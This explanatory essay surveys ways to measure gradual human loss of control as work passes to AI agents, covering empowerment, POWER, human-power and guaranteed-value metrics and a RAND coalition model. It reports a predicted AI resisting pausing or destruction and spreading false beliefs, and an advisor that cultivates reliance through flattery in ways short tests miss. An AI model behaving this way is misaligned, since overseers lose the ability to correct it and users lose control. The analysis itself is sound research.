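# Measuring the gradual loss of human control as work passes to AI agents

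## Delegation, control and gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states, caused by AI replacing people in many small steps. The older worry in AI safety is that a very capable system will seize power quickly, whereas gradual disempowerment happens through handovers that each make sense to the people who decide on them. For example, a firm hands its bookkeeping to software because the software is cheaper, and a ministry does the same with its casework. If this account is right, people could lose the ability to change the direction of their own institutions, with no single point at which they lost it.

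People would presumably notice a sudden takeover, but they might detect a slow one only by measuring it. Measuring a loss of control first requires specifying what control is and how losing it differs from getting help.

### AI agents and the work they do

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages, as well as produce text. For example, a chatbot can explain what is wrong with a spreadsheet, but an agent can also open the file, correct the faulty formula and save the result. Delegation means handing a task or decision to another party. Agents have made it possible to delegate whole jobs to software, and the practice is spreading quickly. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work, grew more than fivefold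 in the first half of 2026.

OpenAI's researchers are further along than most in delegating work to agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been below the hours that people worked. The agents also need less help than they did. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to later company estimates reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

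These numbers do not measure how much control has passed to machines. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whether the agent uses it well or badly, and even a perfect count of useful work would not show who decides what the work is for. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. A company's own claim that its people remain in charge is not strong evidence, but the 3.1 figure does not contradict it.

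### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for worrying about the gradual loss of human control in *Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have, on the whole, given people a fair part of what they want, for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also run on human labour and thought, and so cannot neglect people entirely. Even the cruellest regimes relied on people, so those people kept some influence, and regimes that failed to meet their basic needs eventually collapsed.

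It is unclear how much this second, implicit mechanism contributes. Kulveit and colleagues concede that its importance is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen its absence. This reasonably explains why people might overlook the mechanism, but it also means that history contains no clean test of the premise that it matters.

The next premise is that AI removes institutions' need for people. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become more competitive than people in almost all social functions, including decision-making, art and companionship as well as paid labour. In their clearest example, a state that depends on taxing its citizens' labour has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, but would have little incentive to ensure they were represented if most of its revenue came from taxes on AI profits.

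The forecast is open to question. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. OpenAI's figures fit that assumption, but they cover seven months of one kind of work at one company, whereas the forecast covers almost all the functions of a society.

The other is the step from "the state no longer needs your work" to "you no longer have a say". Retired people do little paid work in most rich countries, but politicians still court them because they vote. A defender of the argument can reply that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and that nobody knows how well voting would work in a country where the state needed almost no one. Kulveit and colleagues add that the same AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for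 voters to organise. This remains the least secure step in the argument, and it matters because if voting and other deliberate means of control keep working after the state stops needing people's work, people can lose their jobs to AI without losing control of their societies.

On this account, the replacement goes so far because of competition. Decision-makers at every level come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist eventually give way to those who do not. This can happen without any AI system wanting power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, adds an earlier stage: before people compete with autonomous agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI working together. If those teams are more efficient but their output drifts away from what people working alone would have valued, important work will drift too,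 even though every team includes a person.

The last premise is that the losses reinforce one another. If voters try to use the state to protect their economic position, the firms that gain from replacing people have an incentive to lobby against them and shape public opinion, and more money to do both as their earnings grow. The obvious remedy for an economic loss therefore depends on politics and culture, which are under the same pressure. The end point Kulveit and colleagues describe is a humanity "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", which they think could lead to extinction. They also hold that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this. An obvious objection is that aligned AI would hand control back to people who asked for it.

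Even readers who doubt several of these steps may want to know whether the process has begun. The argument is of limited help here. It describes an end point at which people have no influence and a mechanism that pushes towards it, but telling whether a particular company or country has moved towards that point requires a definition of control that allows for degrees.

### What it means to be in control

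Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, observe that much of the writing on loss of control never defines control. Most of it concerns whether people can constrain what AI systems do, while Chin and colleagues focus on the people themselves. They define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably.

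Someone who wins the lottery without cheating gets what they wanted but is not in control, because they could not have done it reliably. Nobody is in control of the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. Control is also relative to a goal. Chin and colleagues express this with a function f(g, s), which is "yes" when g is a plausible goal and s is a system that can reliably achieve it. A "system" here is whatever a person or group uses to achieve the goal, such as a thermostat, a classroom or a workforce. For the same person, the function can be "yes" for one goal and "no" for another, even when the second goal is part of the first.

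They then set out four requirements.

The first is the ability to set goals and change them. Goals can fail or stop being worth pursuing, so a company that cannot abandon a failing product has lost some control, even if it chose the product freely.

The second is a working control loop: sensing what is going on, deciding what to do, intervening, and sensing again to see what changed. Each part can fail. Information may arrive late or distorted, the people deciding may be paralysed or misunderstand what they are trying to control, or the action may come at the wrong time.

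The third is requisite variety, which Chin and colleagues take from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. It means having enough capacity to meet disturbances. A heating system lacks it if it can cope with a mild winter but not a blizzard, or if it is powerful but its thermostat reads the temperature only once a year. Only capacity that the system will actually use counts, so if a boiler's owner has set it never to run at full power, the unused power is excluded.

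The fourth is that the goals of the parts fit the goals of the whole. A delivery company that wants parcels to arrive on time needs drivers who want to complete their routes. The goals have to fit only where they affect each other, so it doesn't matter to the company whether a driver is learning the guitar in the evenings.

These last two requirements conflict. A driver with wide discretion can find a way round a closed road, but also has more ways to do something the company would not like. Rules that restrict the driver make the company less able to cope with surprises. Every delegation strikes some balance between the two, and the right balance changes with circumstances.

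Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If AI-generated fake evidence swamps a court, the judges can no longer do what they set out to do, but no one else has gained control. The definition also means that any claim about control has to specify who has it and at what level. The driver controls how the van is driven, while the company controls where the parcels go.

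### An owner and a hired manager

Delegation is common and mostly harmless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change objectives, rules and authority. *Who's in Charge?* likewise treats deferring to an AI as neither a problem in itself nor a sign of disempowerment. What has to change before delegation becomes a loss of control?

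A woman owns three bakeries and hires a manager to run them. He orders the flour, sets the shifts, chooses the recipes and deals with the bank. He does the same jobs in the sixth year as in the first.

| Requirement | In the first year | In the sixth year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals she can set and reset | She tells him to drop the wholesale trade, and he drops it | She would like to drop the wholesale trade, but the loans he took out depend on it |
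| A working loop | She reads the accounts every month and visits the shops | She reads a one-page summary that he writes |
| Capacity to meet disturbances | A senior baker and a bookkeeper could run the shops without him | Both have left, and only he knows the suppliers |
| Goals that fit | His bonus follows profit, which is what she wants | His bonus still follows profit, but she now cares more about keeping her staff |

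The amount of delegation is the same in both columns, and profits may be the same or higher by the sixth year. But the owner, who could decide what happened to her business in the first year, now mostly learns about it afterward. Economists call it a principal-agent problem when a person who takes on a task has motives that conflict with those of the person who assigned it, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies that idea to AI agents. This problem covers the last row of the table. The other rows can get worse even if the manager is perfectly loyal and does nothing wrong, because the owner has lost knowledge, information and people she could have turned to.

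The bakery example also shows the difference between three quantities that are easily confused. The first is how much work the owner has handed over. The second is how much say each person has over their own tasks. The manager has plenty, while a shop assistant may have some say over how to arrange the counter but none over whether the shop stays open. The third is whether the owner can still change the result. Any one of these can change while the other two stay the same.

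Delegation doesn't always reduce control. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which one has to give up control at a lower level to have it at a higher one. For example, a bakery owner who insisted on ordering every sack of flour herself might never have been able to run a third shop.

The sixth year is probably not a disaster. She could hire an accountant to go through the books and a baker to learn the ovens, renegotiate the loans, and be back in charge after an unpleasant few months. Her recovery capacity, meaning the skills, knowledge, staff and authority she would need to do this, is low but not zero. Similarly, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it.

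But her recovery depends on other businesses still employing and training the accountants and bakers she would hire. If every bakery in the country had made the same sensible choice in the same six years, she would find nobody to hire. A series of individually reasonable handovers could then become hard to reverse, and no owner would see this in their own books.

An owner with one manager can talk to him directly, but a person who delegates to AI agents may have many to oversee. Management scholars use "span of control" for the number of workers one manager can effectively manage. Tomašev and colleagues argue for establishing how many AI agents a human expert can oversee reliably, without excessive fatigue or too many errors. At OpenAI, a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once.

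### Four tests for an indicator

An indicator of lost control has to do more than go up when AI use goes up. It should pass four tests.

An indicator must distinguish loss of control from mere delegation. It fails if it gives the same reading for the bakery's first year, when work was only delegated, and its sixth, when control was being lost, even if the readings are accurate. It also fails if it raises an alarm in the first year, because people would soon learn to ignore it.

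The measure must also change while recovery is still possible. A leading indicator changes before a loss happens, while a lagging one changes only afterwards. Chin and colleagues list reliance on lagging indicators as one way the sensing part of a control loop fails. How much warning is needed depends on how long recovery takes. Six months is plenty if the owner can train a new baker in three months, but far too short if training takes four years.

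An indicator of human control must be hard to game, and it must not shift as people get used to having less control. People game an indicator when they have a stake in the result. A manager whose contract requires the owner to approve every large order can send her forty of them on a Friday afternoon, and the record will show forty approvals whether or not she reviewed the orders properly. Even if nobody games the indicator, by the sixth year the owner may sincerely believe that a one-page summary keeps her well informed, because she has forgotten what she used to know.

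Finally, somebody must be able to collect the measure repeatedly, at a reasonable cost, from organisations that may not want to share it. This test tends to conflict with the first. OpenAI describes this difficulty in measuring the pace of its own research, where the amount of code its teams produce is easy to collect but hard to interpret, while more direct measures are complex to develop and validate. Control is, if anything, harder to observe than research progress. The owner can count the manager's orders in an afternoon, but to find out whether she could still run the bakeries without him, she might have to run them herself for a while.

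## Measuring one person's control over outcomes

The owner of the three bakeries could have dropped the wholesale trade in the first year, but by the sixth she no longer could. We could quantify that loss of control by the outcomes she can choose between, by how well she could do if she chose wisely, or by what she could still guarantee if her manager worked against her. Researchers have proposed formal measures of each kind, and these sometimes give completely conflicting results for the same person.

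The measures share a basic model in which the world is in some state, a person takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on both. An AI agent working for her is part of the process that turns her action into a result. The measures therefore depend on how the agent affects the link between her choice and the result, not on how much of the work it does.

### Empowerment: how much a choice can change

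Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005 as a general measure of how much an organism or robot can affect its surroundings. In symbols,

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where s is the current state, A is the person's action and S′ is what she observes afterwards. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing her action reduces the uncertainty about what she will observe. (One bit settles one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.) The maximum runs over all the ways she could spread her choices among the actions open to her.

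Empowerment measures what a person could change, whether or not she ever does. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no wine in the house, because it adds to what they can do. The formula doesn't include a goal, so the same calculation applies to money in a bank account and to the sugar around a bacterium. Influence that the person cannot observe adds nothing to the measure, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out. There is some evidence that the measure matches experience. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) reports that people in a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when it was high.

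*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that empowerment is zero if a person's actions do nothing and log₂ N bits if the person has perfect control over N distinguishable results. Suppose a manager chooses which of four cities will host her company's conference and always gets the one she picks. Her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. She then hands the rest of the job to an AI agent, which compares venues, negotiates and signs the contract. If the agent always books the city she named, her empowerment is still 2 bits, although she now only names the city. An indicator of lost control should likewise stay the same when only the work has passed to an agent.

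Now suppose that half the time the agent ignores her and picks a city at random, attaching a note whenever it does. A booking with a note carries no information about her choice and a booking without one carries 2 bits, so the average is 1 bit. If the agent leaves out the notes, a booking in Lisbon might reflect her choice or the agent's, and the average drops to about 0.45 bits. The notes are useful because they let her notice and object, but she gets the city she chose five times in eight with or without them.

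The formula leaves out goals, so it also counts influence that nobody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two interfaces for a person who has four possible goals and three steps to act. One interface blocks all four goals but lets her flip one of seven irrelevant switches at each step, or leave them alone. She has eight options at each step, so her empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. The other interface freezes the switches and lets her reach any of the four goals, but gives her only 3.7 bits. By this measure, an agent that refused to book the city the manager wanted but consulted her about the napkins, name badges and programme font could look like an improvement.

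A related problem is that the information linking a person's goal to the result can stay the same even when she stops getting what she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface on which a person can pursue either of two goals and succeeds 90% of the time. If someone swaps the connections, so that pursuing either goal delivers the other one, she never succeeds, but the information stays at exactly 0.9 bits.

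### POWER: how well a person could do on average

Turner and his co-authors put goals back into the measure. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and calculate it as an average over them:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, a goal written as a score for every state. V* is the highest total score that anyone starting from s could achieve for that goal. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and sets how much later scores count relative to earlier ones. The formula subtracts R(s) because the person did nothing to bring about the state she is already in, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues built the measure to study AI agents and proved that in many environments, keeping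 options open is optimal for most goals. The measure can equally be applied to a person.

Suppose the manager's liking for each city is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of four such draws averages 0.8, so her POWER is 0.8 with a faithful agent. It is 0.65 with an agent that picks at random half the time, and 0.5, the average of a single draw, with one that ignores her. She therefore scores well above zero even when she has no say at all. If all four cities became more pleasant, her POWER would rise even though she had no more choice than before. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, objects that POWER therefore mixes control with luck.

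The average also depends on which goals one includes. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even a dead end has the highest possible POWER if one assumes that the person wants to be there. They prove that a state with more options has higher POWER under most distributions of goals. This is enough to rank some pairs of situations, but it does not give a firm number for any one of them. A software vendor that wanted a good score could choose a distribution weighted towards the goals its product serves well.

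V* assumes that the person plays perfectly, which can require knowledge nobody has. Even a lottery player would have the power to win, since some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version that replaces the best possible policy with the best one the person knows about. Their example has five end states, and someone who knows how to reach only three of them gets the best of three scores instead of the best of five. If scores are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, that is 0.75 on average instead of 0.83.

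They chose POWER over empowerment partly because empowerment can depend on an arbitrary time horizon. In one of their examples, empowerment alternates between two values for odd and even numbers of steps, so it never settles. In another, two situations have equal empowerment at every horizon, although the person can control an early result and a late result independently in only one of them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole sequences of states, which is one way to fix this.

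### The human power metric: what a person would actually manage

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, also start from goals but drop the assumption of perfect play. Their metric is

power = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where V(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if she were pursuing it, given what she knows, the mistakes she tends to make and how everyone else behaves. The sum runs over every goal she might have. The exponent ζ, which they set to 2, gives extra weight to reliable results. A person who can choose between two certain results has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If she can instead choose between two coin tosses, each leading to one of two results, she can reach four goals with probability one half each, and has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

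With a faithful agent, the conference manager again has 2 bits. With the agent that picks at random half the time, she reaches each of her possible goals with probability 5/8 and has 0.64 bits, whether or not the agent attaches notes.

When a measure of a person's power allows for her mistakes, it can fall as her empowerment rises. A person may not always find the option that suits her, and she is more likely to miss it when there are more options. With six options, a moderately careful chooser (β = 2 in Heitzig and Potham's formula for human error) finds the right one 60% of the time and has about 1.1 bits of power. With twenty, she finds it 28% of the time and has 0.65 bits, while her empowerment rises from 2.6 bits to 4.3. Her power is greatest with roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is about six here. This is relevant to AI agents because they can produce twenty draft plans as easily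 as two.

A successor paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives a similar formula from axioms. Capability, C(s, g), is 1 if goal g already holds in state s. Otherwise it is γ times the average of C over the possible next states, falling to zero if the process ends without the goal. A goal that a person is certain to reach in three steps thus counts as γ³. Individual power is log₂ Σ C^ζ, and the axiom that people with reliable options have more power requires ζ > 1. The new version also requires every state to satisfy at least one possible goal, which keeps individual power from falling below zero.

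Both papers propose that an AI system should try to increase the metric. In a small simulated grid, a robot trained to do this fetched a key, unlocked a door and stepped out of the person's way in all five training runs, without knowing where the person wanted to go. But Heitzig and Potham predict worrying side effects: the system would probably prevent people from destroying it, might refuse to be paused if it judged its help important enough, and might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped those people reach their goals.

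These side effects arise because the metric measures what a person can achieve given how the AI system actually behaves, so someone who can do nothing without the system and anything with it scores high. Heitzig and Potham suggest that one could discourage such dependence by making the system assume a small chance that it will start to act at random, or even against human power. Oberman considers the extreme case of that possibility.

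### Guaranteed value: what a person can be sure of

Oberman measures what a person could still secure if the other party did its worst:

W(x, ε) = max over π, min over σ, of V(x, ε)

Here x is the state of the task and ε is reliance, the share of the person's behaviour that follows an advisor's recommendations. She chooses a plan π to maximise the value V, judged by her own goal, and the advisor chooses messages σ to minimise it. Suppose the manager values Lisbon at 1 and the other cities at 0. If the agent can overrule her half the time, her guaranteed value is 0.5. In practice the agent picks at random when it overrules her, so she gets Lisbon five times in eight, but she has no assurance that it will keep doing so.

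Oberman connects this to the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her at will, even if they leave her alone. The measure uses the person's actual goal, so it needs no distribution of goals. Its weakness, the reverse of POWER's, is that it gives full weight to a worst case that would never happen, so almost anyone who depends on a surgeon or an airline pilot has a low guarantee at that moment.

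### How reliance grows in Oberman's model

Most of Oberman's paper concerns how the guarantee changes over a long relationship. It considers an AI system that can only give advice, which seems safe because the person can always ignore it. For example, a driver who asks an assistant for directions finds that they are usually right and stops checking them. A year later, she follows the route turn by turn and could not work it out alone. Her goals have not changed, and no single piece of advice did any harm.

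In each round, the person does what she would have done anyway with probability 1 − ε, and does what the message recommends with probability ε. Reliance then changes according to

ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where ε′ is reliance in the next round. The first term is existing reliance, a fraction δ of which fades each round. The second is new reliance, which depends on how strongly the advisor's messages cultivate it (η) and on how much room is left for it to grow (1 − ε).

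Suppose η = 0.05 and δ = 0.02. Starting from zero, ε reaches 0.05 after one round and about 0.37 after ten, then levels off near η/(η + δ), or 0.71, where fading cancels growth. If the advisor then stops cultivating, ε shrinks by 2% a round and takes about 34 rounds to halve. The person therefore takes more than three times as long to lose that much reliance as she took to gain it. In the simplest case, where her own choice is worth 1 and the advisor's worst recommendation is worth 0, her guaranteed value per round falls from 1 to 0.63 after ten rounds and to 0.29 once ε levels off.

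An advisor might cultivate reliance without seeking power. Oberman supposes that its reward is the user's approval. A cultivating message, which might be flattering or engaging, is slightly less useful than a plain answer, so it lowers approval by c in the current round. But a more reliant user second-guesses less and approves more, so each unit of reliance adds α to approval in every later round. Whether cultivation raises total approval therefore depends on how long the relationship lasts.

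Oberman's numerical example sets α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, with no fading. A cultivating message in the first round costs 0.1 and then adds 0.01 to approval in each later round. In a session of fifteen rounds there are fourteen later ones, which after discounting are worth 0.097, so the message does not pay. A sixteenth round raises the return to 0.102, and it does. The general threshold is

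τ* = 1 + ln ε̂ / ln γ, with ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ)/(αηγ)

which comes to about 15.6 rounds here. The optimal advisor never cultivates reliance in fifteen-round sessions, and does in sixteen-round ones.

The advisor's incentive to cultivate reliance depends on how long the relationship is expected to last. In a sixteen-round session, only the opening message gains the advisor more reward than it loses, and reliance rises to just 1%. With the same reward but no end date, the same advisor keeps cultivating reliance for 64 rounds, until it passes ε̂ (about 0.47). Someone who tested the advisor only in short sessions would find nothing wrong.

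### What the theorems assume, and why checking once fails

Oberman proves that greater reliance never raises the guarantee, whatever the person's goal. The proof needs two assumptions. One, which Oberman calls Echo, is that for anything the person could do, the advisor has a message that recommends it. This is plausible for a language model, which can recommend almost anything. The proof needs Echo because reliance could otherwise work against the advisor. For example, if the advisor can recommend only B but gains when the person does A, a person who relies on it more is less likely to do A.

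The other assumption, that a person who isn't following the advice acts as though she had not heard it, is more doubtful. It excludes a driver who hears "turn left", infers that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route. Such a person can guarantee herself at least as much as the model allows, so her loss may be smaller than the model implies. Oberman leaves open whether what she can guarantee herself also falls steadily as reliance grows.

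The exact rule for when an advisor stops cultivating applies only if reliance never fades. Oberman has computed the advisor's behaviour with fading reliance for four sets of parameters, but has not proved the general pattern. The model assumes a link between reliance and approval, and its single number for reliance cannot describe someone who trusts an assistant with spelling but not with tax. It also holds the person's goals and unaided ability fixed, so it leaves out any loss of skill through disuse.

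Suppose a regulator tests the advisor at launch, finds that users ignore it, and certifies that no message can shift a user's behaviour by more than her current reliance permits. Every later message passes this check automatically, because the permitted shift grows with her reliance. Measuring how much each message changes her behaviour would not help either, since a message can increase her reliance while recommending what she was already about to do. Oberman proves that no limit calculated only from reliance at launch, ignoring how long the deployment will last, can rule out a near-total loss of control later.

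The theorem applies only to a check made once, so someone who measured reliance again after six months would see that it had risen. It is harder to say how much of a rise is tolerable. With γ = 0.9, Oberman's upper limit on the loss from 5% reliance is half of everything the person could have obtained, because small diversions add up and each can affect every later round.

A cap on reliance protects the guarantee, and wiping the advisor's memory often enough removes the incentive to cultivate, but neither reverses what has already happened. Oberman illustrates this with a world that has a good state and an irreversible bad one. If an advisor pushes towards the bad state in every round, and a cap holds reliance at 5%, the person has a 92% chance of being in the bad state after fifty rounds. Measured from her position at that point, she has lost no further control. Oberman's full index of disempowerment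 therefore compares her position with where she began. It adds together the value lost through changes in the world and the guarantee lost through reliance, then subtracts a credit if the advisor is helping. The bakery owner's loans count towards the first term, and a measure based only on her present options would omit them.

### When an agent acts directly

The model covers advice, which has no effect until a person acts on it. In Oberman's terms, ε = 1 means that the person carries out every recommendation, which makes the advisor a direct agent working through that person. An AI agent with access to a company's accounts starts at ε = 1 for any action it can take without asking. Reliance can't grow any further for those actions, so the equation for its growth adds no information.

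The guarantee then depends on the worst the agent could do with its permissions and how quickly the person could stop or undo it, neither of which is explicit in the model. An agent that can spend up to €500 without asking barely lowers its user's guarantee, however many purchases it makes. If it can sign loans, a single action may lower the guarantee for years. A list of an agent's permissions may therefore be more informative than a history of its use.

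Reliance can still grow in how a person oversees the agent. She might at first read every request for approval and later grant most of them unread, or keep widening the agent's permissions because nothing has gone wrong. Oberman's equation could be applied to the share of requests she approves without reading, but the paper does not do this, and η and δ might have different values there.

### Two hard cases

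The table compares the measures by applying each definition to the manager's four cities in the conference example. It uses ζ = 2 for the human power metric and a value of 1 for the city she wants.

| Situation | Empowerment | POWER | Human power metric | Guaranteed value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent books her choice and cannot do otherwise | 2 bits | 0.80 | 2 bits | 1 |
| It picks at random half the time and tells her | 1 bit | 0.65 | 0.64 bits | 0.5 |
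| It picks at random half the time without telling her | 0.45 bits | 0.65 | 0.64 bits | 0.5 |
| It always picks at random | 0 bits | 0.50 | −2 bits | 0 |
| She has four working buttons without labels | 2 bits | 0.80 | −2 bits | 1 |
| It could always overrule her but never does | 2 bits | 0.80 | 2 bits | 0 |

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* describes a larger version of the button case. If an AI system gives you a remote control for the universe but does not explain the buttons, you have not gained much power. Three of the four measures still give her the maximum score. Empowerment does so because it depends on how many results the buttons can produce, and the other two do so because they assume that she presses the right one. The human power metric gives −2 bits because it models what she would do, and without labels she can only guess. A robot built to raise this metric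 would have a reason to label the buttons.

The other measures can be corrected. Salge and colleagues distinguish a person's actual empowerment from her own estimate of it, which depends on her model of the world. POWER falls to 0.5 if it is calculated only for the policies she knows. It also matters whether she can experiment. With four buttons and reversible results, she could learn as much from a few minutes of pressing as she would from labels. Experimenting doesn't work if the first press is final or if there are too many buttons. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with so many actions that an agent trying them at random would almost certainly never find the two that lead anywhere new. A manager who has two hundred settings for a purchasing agent and understands none of them is probably somewhere between these extremes.

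The last row of the table corresponds to a benevolent advisor whom the person always obeys. The advisor recommends whatever she would have chosen for herself, so she always gets what she wants. Three measures score this case the same as an agent that has no choice but to follow instructions, but guaranteed value is zero. Oberman concludes that "kindness does not restore the guarantee", since the person could not resist if the advisor's recommendations changed.

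Neither verdict is the single correct one, because the measures describe different things. The first three describe what she can get done as things are, and by that standard she has lost nothing. Guaranteed value describes her exposure if things change, for example if the advisor's developer releases a new version. The first three can't detect in advance a loss that comes with the next update. Guaranteed value accounts for that risk, but it also flags every trustworthy assistant.

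If the advisor instead recommends whichever city is best for her, regardless of what she would have chosen, she may be equally happy with the result. But changing her mind now has no effect, so her empowerment and her score on the human power metric are both zero. This result depends on treating her habit of obedience as part of her surroundings. If the habit is treated as her own behavior, she could choose differently tomorrow, and her empowerment is 2 bits however faithfully she obeys. The mathematics doesn't determine which treatment is right, but an experiment could at least show whether people overrule the advice when they have reason to.

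### What a workplace would have to record

An ordinary activity log does not contain enough information to calculate any of these measures. Calculating empowerment requires the probability of each result after each possible choice, including choices that nobody currently makes. A company could estimate these probabilities by sending its agent test requests. About a hundred would be enough to estimate, to within ten percentage points, how often the agent departs from instructions. Someone would also have to decide which results count as different. With many options and several steps, the exact calculation soon requires too much computation.

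The other measures require more information. POWER also requires a distribution of goals. The human power metric requires a list of possible goals, a model of how the workplace responds to people's actions, and a model of what people do when they pursue each goal. Heitzig and Potham leave methods for estimating their metrics in large settings to later work. All four figures describe one person at a time. When a decision requires several people to agree, each of them could have a guaranteed value near zero even though together they form a decisive coalition, a group that can settle the matter if its members agree.

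Reliance is easier to estimate, provided that people record their own choice before they see the advice. If staff pick the AI system's recommended option 60% of the time on their own and 84% of the time after seeing the recommendation, then in Oberman's model 0.84 = ε + (1 − ε) × 0.6, so ε is 0.6. Using the rate of agreement alone would put ε at 0.84. Even the corrected figure does not separate deference from being persuaded by good reasons. Separating them would require observing how people respond when the advice is wrong. Estimating η and δ would take repeated measurements over months, including periods in which people worked without the system.

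*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests an easier approach, measuring how well people can predict a system's behaviour. A manager could write down what she expects the agent to do with a request and compare it with what happens. Poor predictions would suggest that she doesn't know what effect her instructions will have, although good ones would not prove that she could change the result.

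Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer the only one of these methods designed for logs of a system in use. It has two ingredients. Efficacy, P, is the share of tasks in which the person got what she was after. Specificity, K, is the average number of possible goals that a result satisfies, whether or not anybody was pursuing them. With N possible goals, K/N is the rate at which results would satisfy a goal by chance. Their formula converts the gap between P and K/N into a minimum for what they call goal revelation, the number of bits that an observer could learn from the result about which goal the person had:

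goal revelation ≥ P log₂(P / (K/N)) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P) / (1 − K/N))

Suppose a purchasing team has ten possible goals, gets what it asked for 90% of the time, and receives results that satisfy two of the ten on average. The minimum is 1.65 bits, out of a possible 3.32. If the success rate fell to 20%, no better than chance, the minimum would be zero. If the agent never delivered what the team wanted, the minimum would rise to 0.32 bits, because reliable failure also gives information about the goal. The success rate therefore has to be reported with the minimum.

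Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used 1,000 simulated environments, each with fifty states, to test whether one measure could stand in for the rest. Empowerment and goal revelation agreed on the best state in 57.8% of the environments, while goal revelation and a minimum calculated from individual power agreed in 41.8%. The simulation contained no useless switches or crossed wires, so agreement could be lower in a real workplace.

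The method for logs also requires a record of what the person wanted from each task. The most obvious source, her requests to the agent, may be incomplete, because people learn which requests an agent handles well and may stop making the others. Her success rate would then rise as the range of things she tried to do narrowed. One precaution is to list the possible goals before the agent is introduced and keep testing all of them, including those that nobody asks for any more.

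## Measuring control in group decisions

Suppose the owner of the three bakeries takes on four partners, and the five decide by majority whether to drop the wholesale trade. The other four could outvote any one of them, so each partner's guaranteed value is zero, and so is the total. But any three who agree can settle the question. If three later start voting as an AI agent recommends, each partner's guaranteed value will still be zero, even though the other two will have lost their say.

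Adding up each person's chance of deciding does not measure a group's control either. In a referendum with a million voters, each voter has about a 0.08% chance of casting the deciding vote if everyone else tosses a coin, so the chances add up to about 800. The sum is about 1.9 for the five partners and exactly 1 for a dictator, who always decides. But a million voters do not have 800 times as much control over their country as a dictator would. To find out who controls a firm or a state, we have to identify which groups can decide things.

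### The RAND model

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions together. The model's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group that can settle a decision if its members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it needs every one of its members to do this. If five partners decide by majority vote, four who agree form a decisive coalition, but it isn't minimal because three would be enough.

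Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. The first is the distribution of decisive coalitions, which shows whether many different groups can settle a matter or only a few. The second is the size of the minimal coalitions, and the third is their composition, meaning how many members are people and how many are AI systems.

They also describe three ways in which AI can reduce human agency. People can lose their role in a decision, as when a lender automates loan approvals that a committee used to handle. AI systems can join people in making a decision. And an AI system that has no vote can choose which options the voters consider.

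In the model, the process ends when a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why this could be permanent. AI systems in control would have to agree to give it back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many decision-making structures would be costly and complex.

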